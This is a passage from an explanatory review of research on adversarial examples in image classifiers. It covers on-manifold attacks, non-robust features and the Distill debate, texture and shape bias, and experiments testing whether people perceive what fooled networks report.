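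One of their datasets, FONTS, has a known manifold because a program makes every picture by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating a letter from A to J in one of 1,000 fonts. For ordinary attacks, they changed the pixels directly by up to 0.3, then looked for the closest picture the program could have made of the same letter in the same font. The closest picture was almost always the original, so the attack had moved the image almost at right angles to the manifold. They got a similar result for handwritten characters, using a rough estimate of the manifold.

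As in the experiments by Shamir and colleagues, part of this follows from the number of dimensions. The program can transform a given letter in only six ways, while the picture has 784 pixels, so a random change would also be almost at right angles to those six directions.

For on-manifold attacks, Stutz and colleagues changed the settings of the program that generated the images instead of changing the pixels. For datasets without such a program, they trained an image generator for each class and changed its inputs. The changes looked natural, such as a letter at a different angle, a pullover without its collar, or an 8 without its tail. These adversarial examples were considerably harder to find than ordinary ones.

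Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 pictures. As test error fell with more training data, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the mistakes any classifier makes on new pictures, that an attacker has deliberately searched for. Training on on-manifold adversarial examples also improved accuracy on new pictures, though less so where the generator matched the real data poorly.

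This fits the result on the spheres, where a network trained on unlimited data made no errors that anyone could find. Salvatore and colleagues cite the on-manifold examples as proof that the off-manifold account can't be complete, which is true if the account has to cover every mistake an attacker can find. But the faint, noise-like changes that made adversarial examples famous behave like the ordinary attacks here, which lead off the manifold and persist when the network gets better at its task. The evidence comes mostly from images of letters, digits and clothing. On photographs of faces, the generated on-manifold examples were often unrealistic.

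### The region a network labels "cat"

Salvatore and colleagues ask how much of image space a network assigns to a label, not just what happens next to the photographs. They define the network's "perceptual manifold" for a label c as the set of all pictures that get the label with more than 90 per cent confidence:

{x in [0, 1]^D such that p(c | x) > 0.9}

They sample it by following the gradient from random noise, then estimate the dimension of the resulting pictures in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ of the pictures along D perpendicular axes, chosen so that variation along one axis is unrelated to variation along the others:

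(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

If the pictures vary equally along all D axes, the ratio is D. With three axes and variances of 1, 1 and 0.01, it is 2.02, because the pictures barely vary along the third. The other method compares each picture's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which are almost equal in high dimensions. With samples of this size, it gives only a lower limit on the number of dimensions.

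| Network and pictures | Participation ratio: sampled | Participation ratio: photographs | Neighbour method: sampled | Neighbour method: photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | 3,060 | 10 | at least 500 | 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat" (3,072 values) | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, scenes such as bedrooms (150,528 values) | over 135,000 | 20 | at least 3,450 | 45 |

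CLIP gives no confidence for a label, so the researchers required a similarity of at least 0.6 between the image and the caption. They also tried the caption "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" and found the same dimension as for captions describing real scenes. All the CLIP samples looked like noise.

Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch between networks and people "exponential misalignment". They argue that a "cat" region with nearly as many dimensions as image space must pass close to every picture, including every photograph of a dog. This would give adversarial examples and fooling images a common cause.

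They illustrate the argument with an ellipsoid of dimension d, placed at random in an image space of dimension D. The expected squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + (max{0, √(d/6) − R})²

where R is the typical radius of the ellipsoid (the root mean square of its radii). The first term is the distance in directions where the ellipsoid has no extent. The second is the distance that remains in the others if the picture lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge. For CIFAR-10, with radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

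But the fall depends on the size of the ellipsoid as well as its dimension. With R = 1, the formula gives almost the same result for 10 dimensions (510) as for all 3,072 (468). Salvatore and colleagues chose large radii to match their estimate of the volume of a real network's region. Even with those radii, a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while an attack that changes each value by at most 8/255 can't move a CIFAR-10 picture further than 1.74. The toy model predicts the right direction for the effect, but its distances are too long for adversarial examples.

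The researchers also compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Networks with higher robust accuracy had samples of lower dimension, and the search had to move further from the starting noise to reach them. For the most robust networks, the participation ratio averaged about 250, still far above the 10 for photographs. A few of their samples were recognisable, all from labels with unusually low dimensions. In a network with 71 per cent robust accuracy, the recognisable samples were horses (participation ratio 140), dogs (133) and deer (80). Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

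### What the dimension measures

Strictly speaking, the region of pictures a network accepts has the same dimension for every network. If a picture gets 95 per cent confidence, any small enough change to its pixels will leave the confidence above 90 per cent. The picture is therefore surrounded by a small D-dimensional ball of accepted pictures. The same is true of people, who will accept a cat photograph with any pattern of very faint static added. The participation ratio instead measures how widely a sample spreads, and the figure used for people covers only photographs.

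The spread of the samples also depends on where the search starts. Random noise varies equally in every direction. For N noise pictures with D values each, the participation ratio is about D / (1 + D/N). Salvatore and colleagues sampled a million pictures for CIFAR-10. For that many noise pictures of the same size, the formula gives 3,063, and their figure for the standard network is 3,060. For a million noise pictures of ImageNet size, the formula gives about 131,000, close to their figures for CLIP and a standard ImageNet network.

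The measurement for standard networks therefore can't distinguish a vast "cat" region from noise that the search has barely altered. Other results suggest that the search barely altered the noise. For the networks with the highest measured dimensions, the finished pictures were very close to the starting noise and still had the flat frequency spectrum of white noise. This could also explain why a gibberish caption gave the same dimension as a real one.

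Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search for one label, "truck", starting from photographs, to compare the distances. These searches had to move slightly less far than those starting from noise. If photographs move only a little, they keep roughly their original spread, so samples from the same "truck" region would look low-dimensional.

The short distances are solid evidence that near almost any picture, photograph or noise, there is another that a standard network confidently labels "truck". But this is the vulnerability that the dimension was supposed to explain.

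For the most robust networks, the starting noise can't explain the result. The search moved a squared distance of about 600, more than the 512 that typically separates two random pictures, and the samples ended up much less spread out than the noise. These networks may accept a narrower range of pictures, or the gradient search may reach the same few peaks from many starting points and miss the rest of the region. Some searches on robust networks needed a different optimiser or added noise, so the method varied.

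The 90 per cent threshold isn't equally strict for all networks either. Robust networks are usually less than 90 per cent confident even when they label a photograph correctly, so most photographs would fall outside their regions. CLIP's threshold also excludes most photographs, since a photograph that matches a simple caption scores only about 0.3, barely above the 0.25 for white noise. Setting the threshold at each network's usual confidence on photographs would show how much of the trend comes from these differences in strictness.

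One of Salvatore and colleagues' networks resists attacks on 43 per cent of test photographs, yet the participation ratios for its labels range from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, which is almost the maximum. This makes their conclusion that networks can't become robust without a much lower dimension doubtful, at least for partial robustness. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to lower the dimension, so the correlation also doesn't show whether a lower dimension makes a network robust or is a by-product of the training that does.

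## Do networks use real patterns that people ignore?

On the off-manifold account, the faint patterns that change a network's label are accidents of training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that many of these patterns are real evidence. In ordinary collections of photographs, some patterns that people can't see do predict the label. Nothing in training for accuracy alone stops a network from using them, and an attacker can fool the network by faking them.

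### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as a score for how furry the picture looks. They consider two labels, for example y = +1 for cats and y = −1 for dogs. They also shift and scale each feature so that its average over all pictures is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

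average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to every picture:

average of [ minimum over δ in S of y × f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

S is the set of allowed changes, as in adversarial training. A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second.

Suppose a score for ear shape averages +0.8 for cats and −0.8 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by only 0.1. The worst-case average for cats is +0.7, so the feature is robust. A faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels might average +0.5 for cats and −0.5 for dogs, but tiny changes to all those pixels could add up to a shift of 2. The worst-case average for cats is then −1.5, so the pattern points to the wrong label.

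Ordinary training rewards a feature only for being useful. Ilyas and colleagues show the effect of this in a simple model where the pictures of each class follow a bell curve. If the measurements vary independently, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its average divided by its variance. Suppose cats average 1 on a coarse measurement and 0.1 on a faint one, dogs average −1 and −0.1, and the standard deviations are 1 and 0.05. The weights are then 1 and 40. The table shows the accuracy of this classifier and of one that ignores the faint measurement.

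| Measurements used | No attack | Attack of L2 length 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 98.7% | 9% |
| Coarse only | 84.1% | 78.8% |

Relying on the faint measurement makes the classifier more accurate on unaltered pictures. In the model, adversarial training lowers the measurement's weight, as if it were noisier than it is. Robustness doesn't always reduce accuracy, though. Ilyas and colleagues also describe data that a classifier could label perfectly even under attack, but on which ordinary training produces a classifier that is accurate and vulnerable to attack.

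### Training on wrong labels

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on pictures that all appear to have the wrong label:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled photographs.
2. Choose a wrong label for each photograph, either at random or by a fixed rule.
3. Alter the photograph slightly until the network gives it the wrong label.
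4. Store the altered photograph under that wrong label.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the altered photographs alone.
6. Test the new network on clean photographs with their correct labels.

A fixed rule might relabel every cat as "deer" and every deer as "dog". The new network trains on cats with a faint deer pattern, labelled "deer", and deer with a faint dog pattern, labelled "dog". If it learns to classify images by the visible animal, it will label a clean photograph of a deer "dog". It can label the deer correctly only by using the faint pattern.

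The table gives accuracy on clean test photographs. Restricted ImageNet is a part of ImageNet sorted into a few broad categories.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. If the alterations exploited only quirks of the first network, the new network would have learned nothing from them about clean photographs.

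In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several comments on the paper in the online journal Distill, Goh (2019) found a loophole in the version with random labels. An attack can also change a robust feature slightly. Suppose the ear score is +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and the attack can move it by 0.1. With random labels, the score is at first unrelated to the label. After the attack, it averages +0.1 in the pictures labelled "cat" and −0.1 in those labelled "dog", so a network could learn about ears from this trace. Goh calculated that such traces can explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88 per cent.

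Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answer in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they designed the fixed rule to exclude this explanation. With two labels, a cat relabelled "dog" still has an ear score of 0.9. A network that learned from ears would therefore learn the labels the wrong way round and do worse than guessing on clean photographs. The 43.7 per cent is better evidence than the higher figure for random labels.

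A second experiment removed the non-robust features instead. For each photograph, Ilyas and colleagues took an unrelated photograph and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network's last layer of features responded to it nearly as it did to the first. This is much like making a metamer. They gave the adjusted photograph the first one's label and trained a new network normally on the resulting pictures. The new network resisted attacks fairly well, although it had never trained on an adversarial example. When they used an ordinary network to make the pictures, a network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness. Fragility therefore depends partly on the training pictures, not only on the network's design or training method.

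### Why attacks transfer

Useful non-robust features would explain why adversarial examples often transfer between networks. Two networks trained on similar photographs will probably learn many of the same faint patterns, so an attacker who fakes one of these patterns to fool the first network can also fool the second.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues made fixed-rule pictures with a ResNet-50 and trained networks of five other designs on them. The designs that learned most from these pictures, judged by accuracy on clean photographs, were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when given ordinary training instead. With only five designs, the trend could have other causes, such as some designs being more similar to a ResNet-50.

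### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made adversarial examples that don't transfer and contain no useful pattern that a new network can learn. He used one ResNet-18 as the target and ten others, trained from different random starting weights, as a check. Instead of only lowering the target's loss for the wrong label, his attack lowers the sum

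J(target; x, wrong label) + average over the ten others of J(other; x, correct label)

The second term steers the search away from changes that would also fool the other networks, including changes that add real features of the wrong class. To get a photograph of a dog classified as a plane, an ordinary attack might make it bluer, because planes often appear against the sky. Nakkiran's attack searches for a change that fools only the target network.

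He then repeated the experiment with wrong labels on CIFAR-10, shifting each label one place down the list. The table shows how often each attack fooled its target and a new network. The last two columns show how often a network trained on the altered pictures gave clean photographs their true label and how often the shifted one.

| Attack | Fools target (%) | Fools new network (%) | True label (%) | Shifted label (%) |
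|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| Ordinary, L2 | 99.9 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

The new network trained on Nakkiran's pictures learned from the visible objects and applied the shifted labels to them. It learned almost nothing about real photographs from the faint changes, even though those changes fooled the network they targeted nearly every time.

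Engstrom and colleagues accept the result. They say they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not all, which means that removing the bugs would not be enough to make networks robust. They add that the result strengthens their account of transfer, because the examples that carry no useful features are the ones that don't transfer.

They also say networks trained on their own fixed-rule pictures followed the faint patterns more than the visible objects. In Nakkiran's ordinary attacks, the true label narrowly beat the shifted one with L2 changes but lost clearly with L-infinity changes. How much a network learns from the faint patterns evidently depends on how the attacker makes them.

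Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns. The pictures are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and one in ten has the wrong label. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple classifier can resist changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9 per cent of them, including the mislabelled ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel could then change its answer on almost every test picture. To fit a mislabelled white picture surrounded by correctly labelled ones, the network's output has to change steeply over tiny distances. After one pass through the training pictures, before it had fitted the wrong labels, the network was still robust.

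### Disputes over the definition

Nakkiran thinks the definition of a non-robust feature is uninformative because every collection of pictures has such features. Given any robust feature, we can define a second one that agrees with it on every real photograph but gives the opposite answer on slightly altered versions of them. The second feature is useful and non-robust, but we learn nothing about the photographs from it. This example restates the off-manifold account in terms of features, so the definition alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

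Goh raised a related problem in another comment. Adding a robust, useful feature to a fragile one that predicts nothing can produce a feature that is useful but not robust. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows this, but argue that their experiment rules it out. An attack on such a combination would change only the fragile part, and the useful part would still indicate the original object, so a network trained on the fixed-rule pictures would fail on clean photographs. The experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the definition expresses.

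Eric Wallace, another commenter, suggested that the new network simply copies the first one, whose answers serve as its labels. Engstrom and colleagues reply that it can't be copying the weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs. They say it could only be copying the features, and that if these help the new network classify clean photographs, they must be useful there.

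Nakkiran points out that, by the same logic as the experiment, a network trained on invisibly altered pictures with correct labels will tend to give clean photographs a predictable wrong label. Going by the accuracy Ilyas and colleagues measured, this would happen about 43.7 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10.

### Later tests

In the original experiments, the classifier that supplied the non-robust features and the one that used them were both trained on labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tested whether these features also help networks that learn in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of a picture. They helped these networks much less, while robust features remained useful. The paper concludes that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts for one type of training than to general knowledge about pictures. The original result still holds because the patterns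 do predict labels, but they are useful in a narrower sense.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that adversarial examples arise from how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with the others, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, so changing one feature also slightly changes the readings for others. If 1,000 features unrelated to cats each overlap with "cat" by 0.05, an attacker who shifts each of them by 0.02 in the right direction changes the reading for "cat" by 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1.

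Gorton and Lewis found that in small artificial networks, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and changing robustness changed superposition. In a ResNet-18, they showed only that adversarial training changes superposition, so their results don't establish whether interference between features causes most of the fragility in image classifiers.

### Fine detail and broad shapes

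Some of these patterns may be in an image's high spatial frequencies. Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across a picture. Low frequencies carry the broad layout, and high frequencies carry fine detail. In the Distill discussion, Engstrom and colleagues recount that Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer showed a network can learn to classify photographs from their high frequencies alone, even though the filtered pictures look meaningless to people.

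Reliance on fine detail may not fully explain why networks are fragile. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested this explanation using networks trained in earlier work to match people's brain responses to pictures while also learning the labels. The networks that matched later stages of the brain's visual system were more robust.

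Shao and colleagues inferred which frequencies a network relied on by measuring the frequencies in the adversarial changes that fooled it, because an attack that can change an image only slightly should concentrate on whatever the network is most sensitive to. They compared seven brain-matched networks with four others. More robust networks relied more on frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image (a correlation of 0.87 with robustness) and less on those from 56 to 112 (−0.81). Robustness correlated most strongly with reliance on the band from 28 to 56 cycles (0.98), which earlier experiments had found to be crucial for human object recognition.

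They then trained new networks to favour particular bands. In 30 or 50 per cent of the training pictures, they kept one band intact and shifted the waves in all the others sideways at random, which destroys the shapes those waves form. Networks trained to favour the 28-to-56 band relied on it more but became less robust. Favouring the lowest frequencies improved robustness a little, though much less than brain matching had, even when it shifted the network's reliance on frequencies much further than brain matching did. Favouring both bands together also reduced robustness.

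The near-perfect correlation is therefore not evidence that relying on this band makes a network robust. Shao and colleagues suggest that the training made the networks rely on the band without teaching them what information to extract from it. Two patterns with the same frequency can differ completely in whether they survive small changes. However, their method altered whole training pictures, whereas the brain has cells tuned to many frequencies side by side. A network with a more selective mix might therefore behave differently.

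### Texture and shape

Networks also weigh some visible features differently than people do. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures whose shape and texture matched different objects, such as a cat with elephant skin. People went by the shape almost every time, while four classifiers tended to go by the texture, according to Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*. Geirhos and colleagues point out that networks restricted to small patches can still recognise ImageNet objects, so local texture alone could be enough for the task.

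*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* describes a similar test of VGG-19 with 40 silhouettes, each covered in another object's texture. The label that matched the shape ranked first for only 5 of them, and its average rank was 209 out of 1,000. Shape mattered more than texture for artefacts and other rigid objects, but less than texture for animals.

People can see elephant skin but give it less weight, and an attacker can't add it with an invisible change, so it is not a non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. The texture experiments support the broader claim that networks use whatever predicts the label, but they are not evidence that networks use patterns people can't see.

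Newer networks still have trouble with shape. In a September 2026 paper in the journal iScience, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks. The news agency dpa-AFX reports in *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* that they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur without an outline, or many small copies of an object that filled the picture and left no overall shape.

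No network reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all the conditions. When only the silhouette was left, the networks consistently did worse than people. ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos* (2026) reports that they fell behind whenever recognition depended on overall shape alone. Networks trained on pictures paired with text resembled people more closely overall, but they lost this advantage when the researchers disrupted or isolated the shape.

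In a follow-up experiment, the team filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People could still name them easily, but most of the networks labeled them as things like "crossword puzzle", "chain mail" or "window grille", according to Deutschlandfunk's *Studie* (2026). A field of crosses does look like chain mail up close, so these images contain two real cues, and people relied on the outline while most of the networks relied on the pattern. The black silhouettes are stronger evidence that networks are weak at recognizing shape, because silhouettes have no inner pattern to compete with the outline. The fooling images in which extra copies of a part raised AlexNet's confidence fit the same tendency to give details more weight than their arrangement.

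Researchers disagree about what causes texture bias. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that it comes from the design of convolutional networks and that more data will not remove it. Geirhos and colleagues had already found that the bias comes with training on ImageNet and that a network can learn to use shape more. The iScience study included networks of many designs, so convolution alone probably can't explain why none of them matched people. How researchers measure shape also matters. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) notes that many tests use only an object's outline, although shading and inner contours also reveal shape, especially from unusual angles.

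### Knowledge or artefact?

If a pattern predicts the label but people can't see it, has a network that uses it learned something about the world, or only picked up an artefact?

Ilyas and colleagues lean towards the first answer. They argue that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature, and that a feature counts as non-robust only because people chose which changes to an image should not matter. They conclude that if a network relies on features that mean nothing to people, any explanation of its decisions that makes sense to people will leave out part of what the network does.

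The experiments show that the patterns hold in new photographs from the same collection, but not that the patterns belong to the objects. Suppose most of the frogs in a collection were photographed with one brand of camera, whose sensor leaves a faint trace. The trace would predict "frog" in both the training and test photographs, and separately trained networks would all learn it. But it would be missing from photographs of frogs taken with a different camera. High test accuracy and transfer between networks can't distinguish this trace from a real but invisible property of frogs, whereas a test on photographs from independent sources could.

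The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, argues that an artefact can still carry information. He compares artefacts to lens flare in a photograph. The flare comes from light interacting with the lens, not from an object in the scene, but someone who understands how it arises can use it to work out where the sun was. On this view, knowing that a pattern is an artefact isn't enough to decide whether to discard it. People would also need to know how the pattern arises and when it stops being reliable, and nobody knows either for most non-robust features.

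## Do people see anything of what the network reports?

If faint patterns in photographs predict the label, people may be slightly sensitive to them too, even if they can't say what they noticed. Whether an experiment detects this sensitivity depends on the task. Researchers could show people a square of coloured static and ask them to name what it shows in their own words, choose between "robin" and "centipede", or guess which of those two labels a network gave it. People who can't name anything in it might still do better than chance on the other two tasks.

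*Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020) found that people can understand some distorted speech that had seemed intelligible only to software. Earlier researchers had distorted voice commands so that software could still recognise them but none of their listeners could write down the words. Lepori and Firestone made recordings by the same method, and their listeners could tell them from the same recordings played backwards, supply the last word of familiar phrases, and solve simple sums.

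Free naming can therefore miss much of what people perceive. Forced choices can overstate it, because people who recognise nothing still have to pick a label and will sometimes match the network by luck. The four main studies of how people respond to adversarial images relied on forced choices, so a match with the network doesn't necessarily mean that anyone recognised the object. For a test released in 2026, Borji added a "Cannot tell" button to separate recognition from lucky guesses.

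### A glimpse of an altered photograph

Because nobody can calculate a gradient for a human brain, Elsayed and colleagues relied on the fact that an image made to fool many networks is more likely to fool another one. They averaged the logits of ten convolutional ImageNet networks and altered photographs in small gradient steps until the result favored the wrong class. Few people know all of ImageNet's dog breeds, so the researchers added the breeds' probabilities together to get one for "dog". They kept only pictures that fooled all ten networks.

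They also added a layer in front of each network to imitate the human eye, which sees sharply only near the centre of its gaze. The layer blurred the picture more and more towards its edges. The researchers set the amount of blur from the size of the picture, the viewer's distance from the screen and measurements of macaque vision. An attack on these networks can't rely on fine detail that a viewer would miss.

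Each colour value could change by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, a change people could see. The 38 participants had to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. A picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten bursts of black-and-white noise. At this speed people make mistakes even on clean photographs, so a small change in accuracy is easier to measure.

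Any strong pattern might make a photograph harder to recognise, so as a control Elsayed and colleagues turned each adversarial pattern upside down before adding it to its photograph. The flipped pattern was just as strong but no longer lined up with the picture. Flipped patterns changed the answers of two other networks on at most about 1.5 per cent of pictures, while the aligned patterns fooled them 57 to 89 per cent of the time.

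In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reported that people's error rate was between 4 and 9 percentage points higher with the aligned patterns, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Accuracy was lower with the aligned pattern in 61 of 91 cases, counting each participant once for every pair of classes they worked on.

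The flipped control does not rule out the possibility that an aligned pattern hides something important, such as a cat's ears, while the flipped one lands on the background. Elsayed and colleagues therefore also showed pictures for which both answers were wrong, such as an aeroplane altered towards "dog" when the choices were "cat" and "dog". People chose the targeted class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes. Hiding part of an aeroplane gives nobody a reason to prefer "dog" to "cat", so this is better evidence that the pattern itself influenced people. The bias was statistically significant only among the faster responses.

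People were rarely fooled when Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test online without a time limit. The error rate was 13.5 per cent with aligned patterns and 8.9 per cent with flipped ones. The researchers accept that hidden features may explain part of the original effect.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that common attacks on the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10 often made people mislabel them too. The paper contrasts this with the finding that people usually answer correctly when they have enough time. But people also make mistakes when a picture is just degraded, so an error doesn't necessarily mean they saw what the network reported.

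### Guessing what the machine said

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), Zhou and Firestone told people that a machine had given some pictures surprising labels and asked them to guess the labels. Most of the experiments had about 200 participants each. The first three used 48 of the patterned fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved for AlexNet.

When people chose between AlexNet's label and a random label from another picture, they picked AlexNet's 74 per cent of the time. In a harder version, the alternative was AlexNet's second choice, such as "pretzel" for a golden blob that it labelled "bagel". In another, people saw all 48 labels at once. Zhou and Firestone also ran this 48-label version with the question "What is this?" instead of asking people to guess the machine's answer.

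For most experiments, Zhou and Firestone emphasised the share of people who agreed with the network more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the same data and calculated the average share of pictures on which a person agreed with the network. The table shows both measures, in per cent.

| Pictures and task | People above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
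|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned, random alternative | 98 | 74.2 | 50 |
| Patterned, network's second choice | 91 | 61.6 | 50 |
| Patterned, 48 labels, guess the machine | 88 | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| Patterned, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90 | 10.0 | 2.1 |
| Static, pick one of 8 pictures for a label | 81 | 29.0 | 12.5 |
| Altered digits, 9 options | 89 | 16.0 | 11.1 |
| Photographs with a small noisy patch | 87 | 73.5 | 50 |
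| 3D objects with altered surfaces | 83 | 59.6 | 50 |

With 48 labels, someone guessing blindly would match the network on one picture on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, plus half of those with exactly one. A person with two matches counted as much as a person with 48. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that if everyone guessed blindly, about 26 per cent would get at least two matches and 37 per cent exactly one, so the method would report 45 per cent agreement. The actual figures of 88 and 90 per cent are well above that, so the agreement isn't just luck. But it is small, and none of the 335 people in these two experiments matched the network on even half of the pictures.

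The results also don't look like recognition. Suppose people recognised a share q of the pictures and guessed blindly on the rest. With k options, average agreement would be

q + (1 − q) / k

For the same pictures, q is then 48 per cent with two labels but only 8 per cent with 48 labels. A person who recognised a bagel would recognise it regardless of how many other labels were on the screen. More probably, people used a colour or a shape to rule out unlikely labels. A golden blob fits "bagel" better than "pinwheel", but a list of 48 labels is likely to include several that fit about equally well.

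Agreement also varied widely between pictures. One pattern labelled "chain-link fence" did look like one, but on 21 of the 48 pictures, agreement was at or below chance. When people chose from the full list, their most common answer differed from AlexNet's for at least three-quarters of the pictures.

For these patterns, average agreement was almost the same whether people guessed the machine's answer or said what the picture was, so the instruction seems to have made little difference. But with the altered digits, people could plainly see the original digit and the task didn't let them choose it, so their answers show which wrong digit they thought a machine would report, not what they saw.

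### Changing the alternatives and the pictures

Dujmović and colleagues then tested how far the agreement depended on the labels people could choose from. They used ten of the patterned pictures, each with the network's label and three alternatives. When the alternatives were random, people agreed with the network 49.8 per cent of the time. When the alternatives shared a visible feature of the picture, agreement fell to 28.5 per cent, where guessing would give 25. In one of these harder sets, the picture was a glowing orange curve that AlexNet labelled "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp".

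Agreement between people and the network depended just as much on the choice of picture. Nguyen and colleagues had bred several pictures for each label, and Dujmović and colleagues asked people which looked most and least like the named object. Other participants agreed with the network far more often than chance on the pictures chosen as most like the object and less often than chance on those chosen as least like it, although the network was equally confident about both. In a test with ten options, where guessing would produce 10 per cent agreement, agreement was 26 per cent for pictures bred to fool ImageNet networks and close to 10 per cent for those bred to fool digit networks.

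Studies of images that look like static gave conflicting results. Zhou and Firestone found some agreement between people and the network on eight such images, though they noted that a small object seemed to be visible in many of them on close inspection. Dujmović and colleagues made new ones by adjusting random noise along the gradient until AlexNet or ResNet-18 was more than 99 per cent confident in a label. People saw three of these images at a time and picked the one that contained a named object. They did no better than chance overall, and not significantly better than chance on any single image.

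Zhou and Firestone conjectured that people will tend to think adversarial images resemble the target class if the network recognises ordinary images as well as people do, and the attack adds visible noise and also works on other networks. To test images that transfer, Dujmović and colleagues chose 20 pictures that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. People agreed with the networks more often than chance when the other labels were random, but less often than chance when the other labels described the picture well. These results fit the conjecture if "resemble" only means a better match than a random label, but not if people have to prefer the network's label to other plausible ones.

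The way the alternatives were chosen helps explain the result below chance. Before the experiment, 20 other people each suggested three labels for every picture, and the researchers used these suggestions to choose the alternatives. Participants then had to choose between the network's label and labels close to what other people had said they saw. This makes the agreement rate a poor estimate of how often people and networks agree in general. But of the four studies, this one came closest to free naming, and it suggests that people usually don't see what the networks report in these pictures. The networks had the same alternatives among their 1,000 labels and still gave their own label a median confidence of 92.6 per cent.

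### Unlimited time and changes of two brightness steps

Veerabadran and colleagues tested people under more ordinary conditions than fooling images or brief glimpses. They used photographs with much fainter changes, of 2 to 16 brightness steps, and let people look for as long as they liked. Participants chose which of two altered versions of the same photograph looked more like, for example, a cat. Both versions showed the same object, so the object couldn't determine the choice. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments.

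| The two versions | How far choices of the predicted version exceeded 50 per cent |
|---|---|
| A cat altered to look more or less like a cat to networks | 3 to 5 points |
| Another object altered towards "cat", or with the same pattern mirrored | 5 to 7 points |
| Another object altered towards "cat" or towards "truck" | 5 to 7 points |

Cats and trucks here represent several classes. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals over all four strengths of change. In every experiment, people were biased in the direction the networks predicted.

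A difference in image quality might explain some of this. In the experiment with only cats, the pattern could have sharpened one picture and blurred the other. The mirrored pattern has the same strength and statistics as the original, but a further test showed that the picture with the original pattern looked more distorted. The researchers found that people weren't choosing based on this distortion. The comparison between "cat" and "truck" addresses the concern about image quality more directly, because people judged the same pair of pictures under both questions.

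Suppose the picture altered towards "truck" looks more damaged than the one altered towards "cat", so people would choose the "cat" picture 60 per cent of the time whatever the question. If the patterns also have a real effect of 2 points, people will choose the "cat" picture 62 per cent of the time when asked which looks more like a cat, and 58 per cent when asked which looks more like a truck. Their choices then match the prediction 62 per cent of the time for cats and 42 per cent for trucks. Averaging the two gives 52 per cent, which cancels out the preference for the less damaged picture and leaves the 2-point effect.

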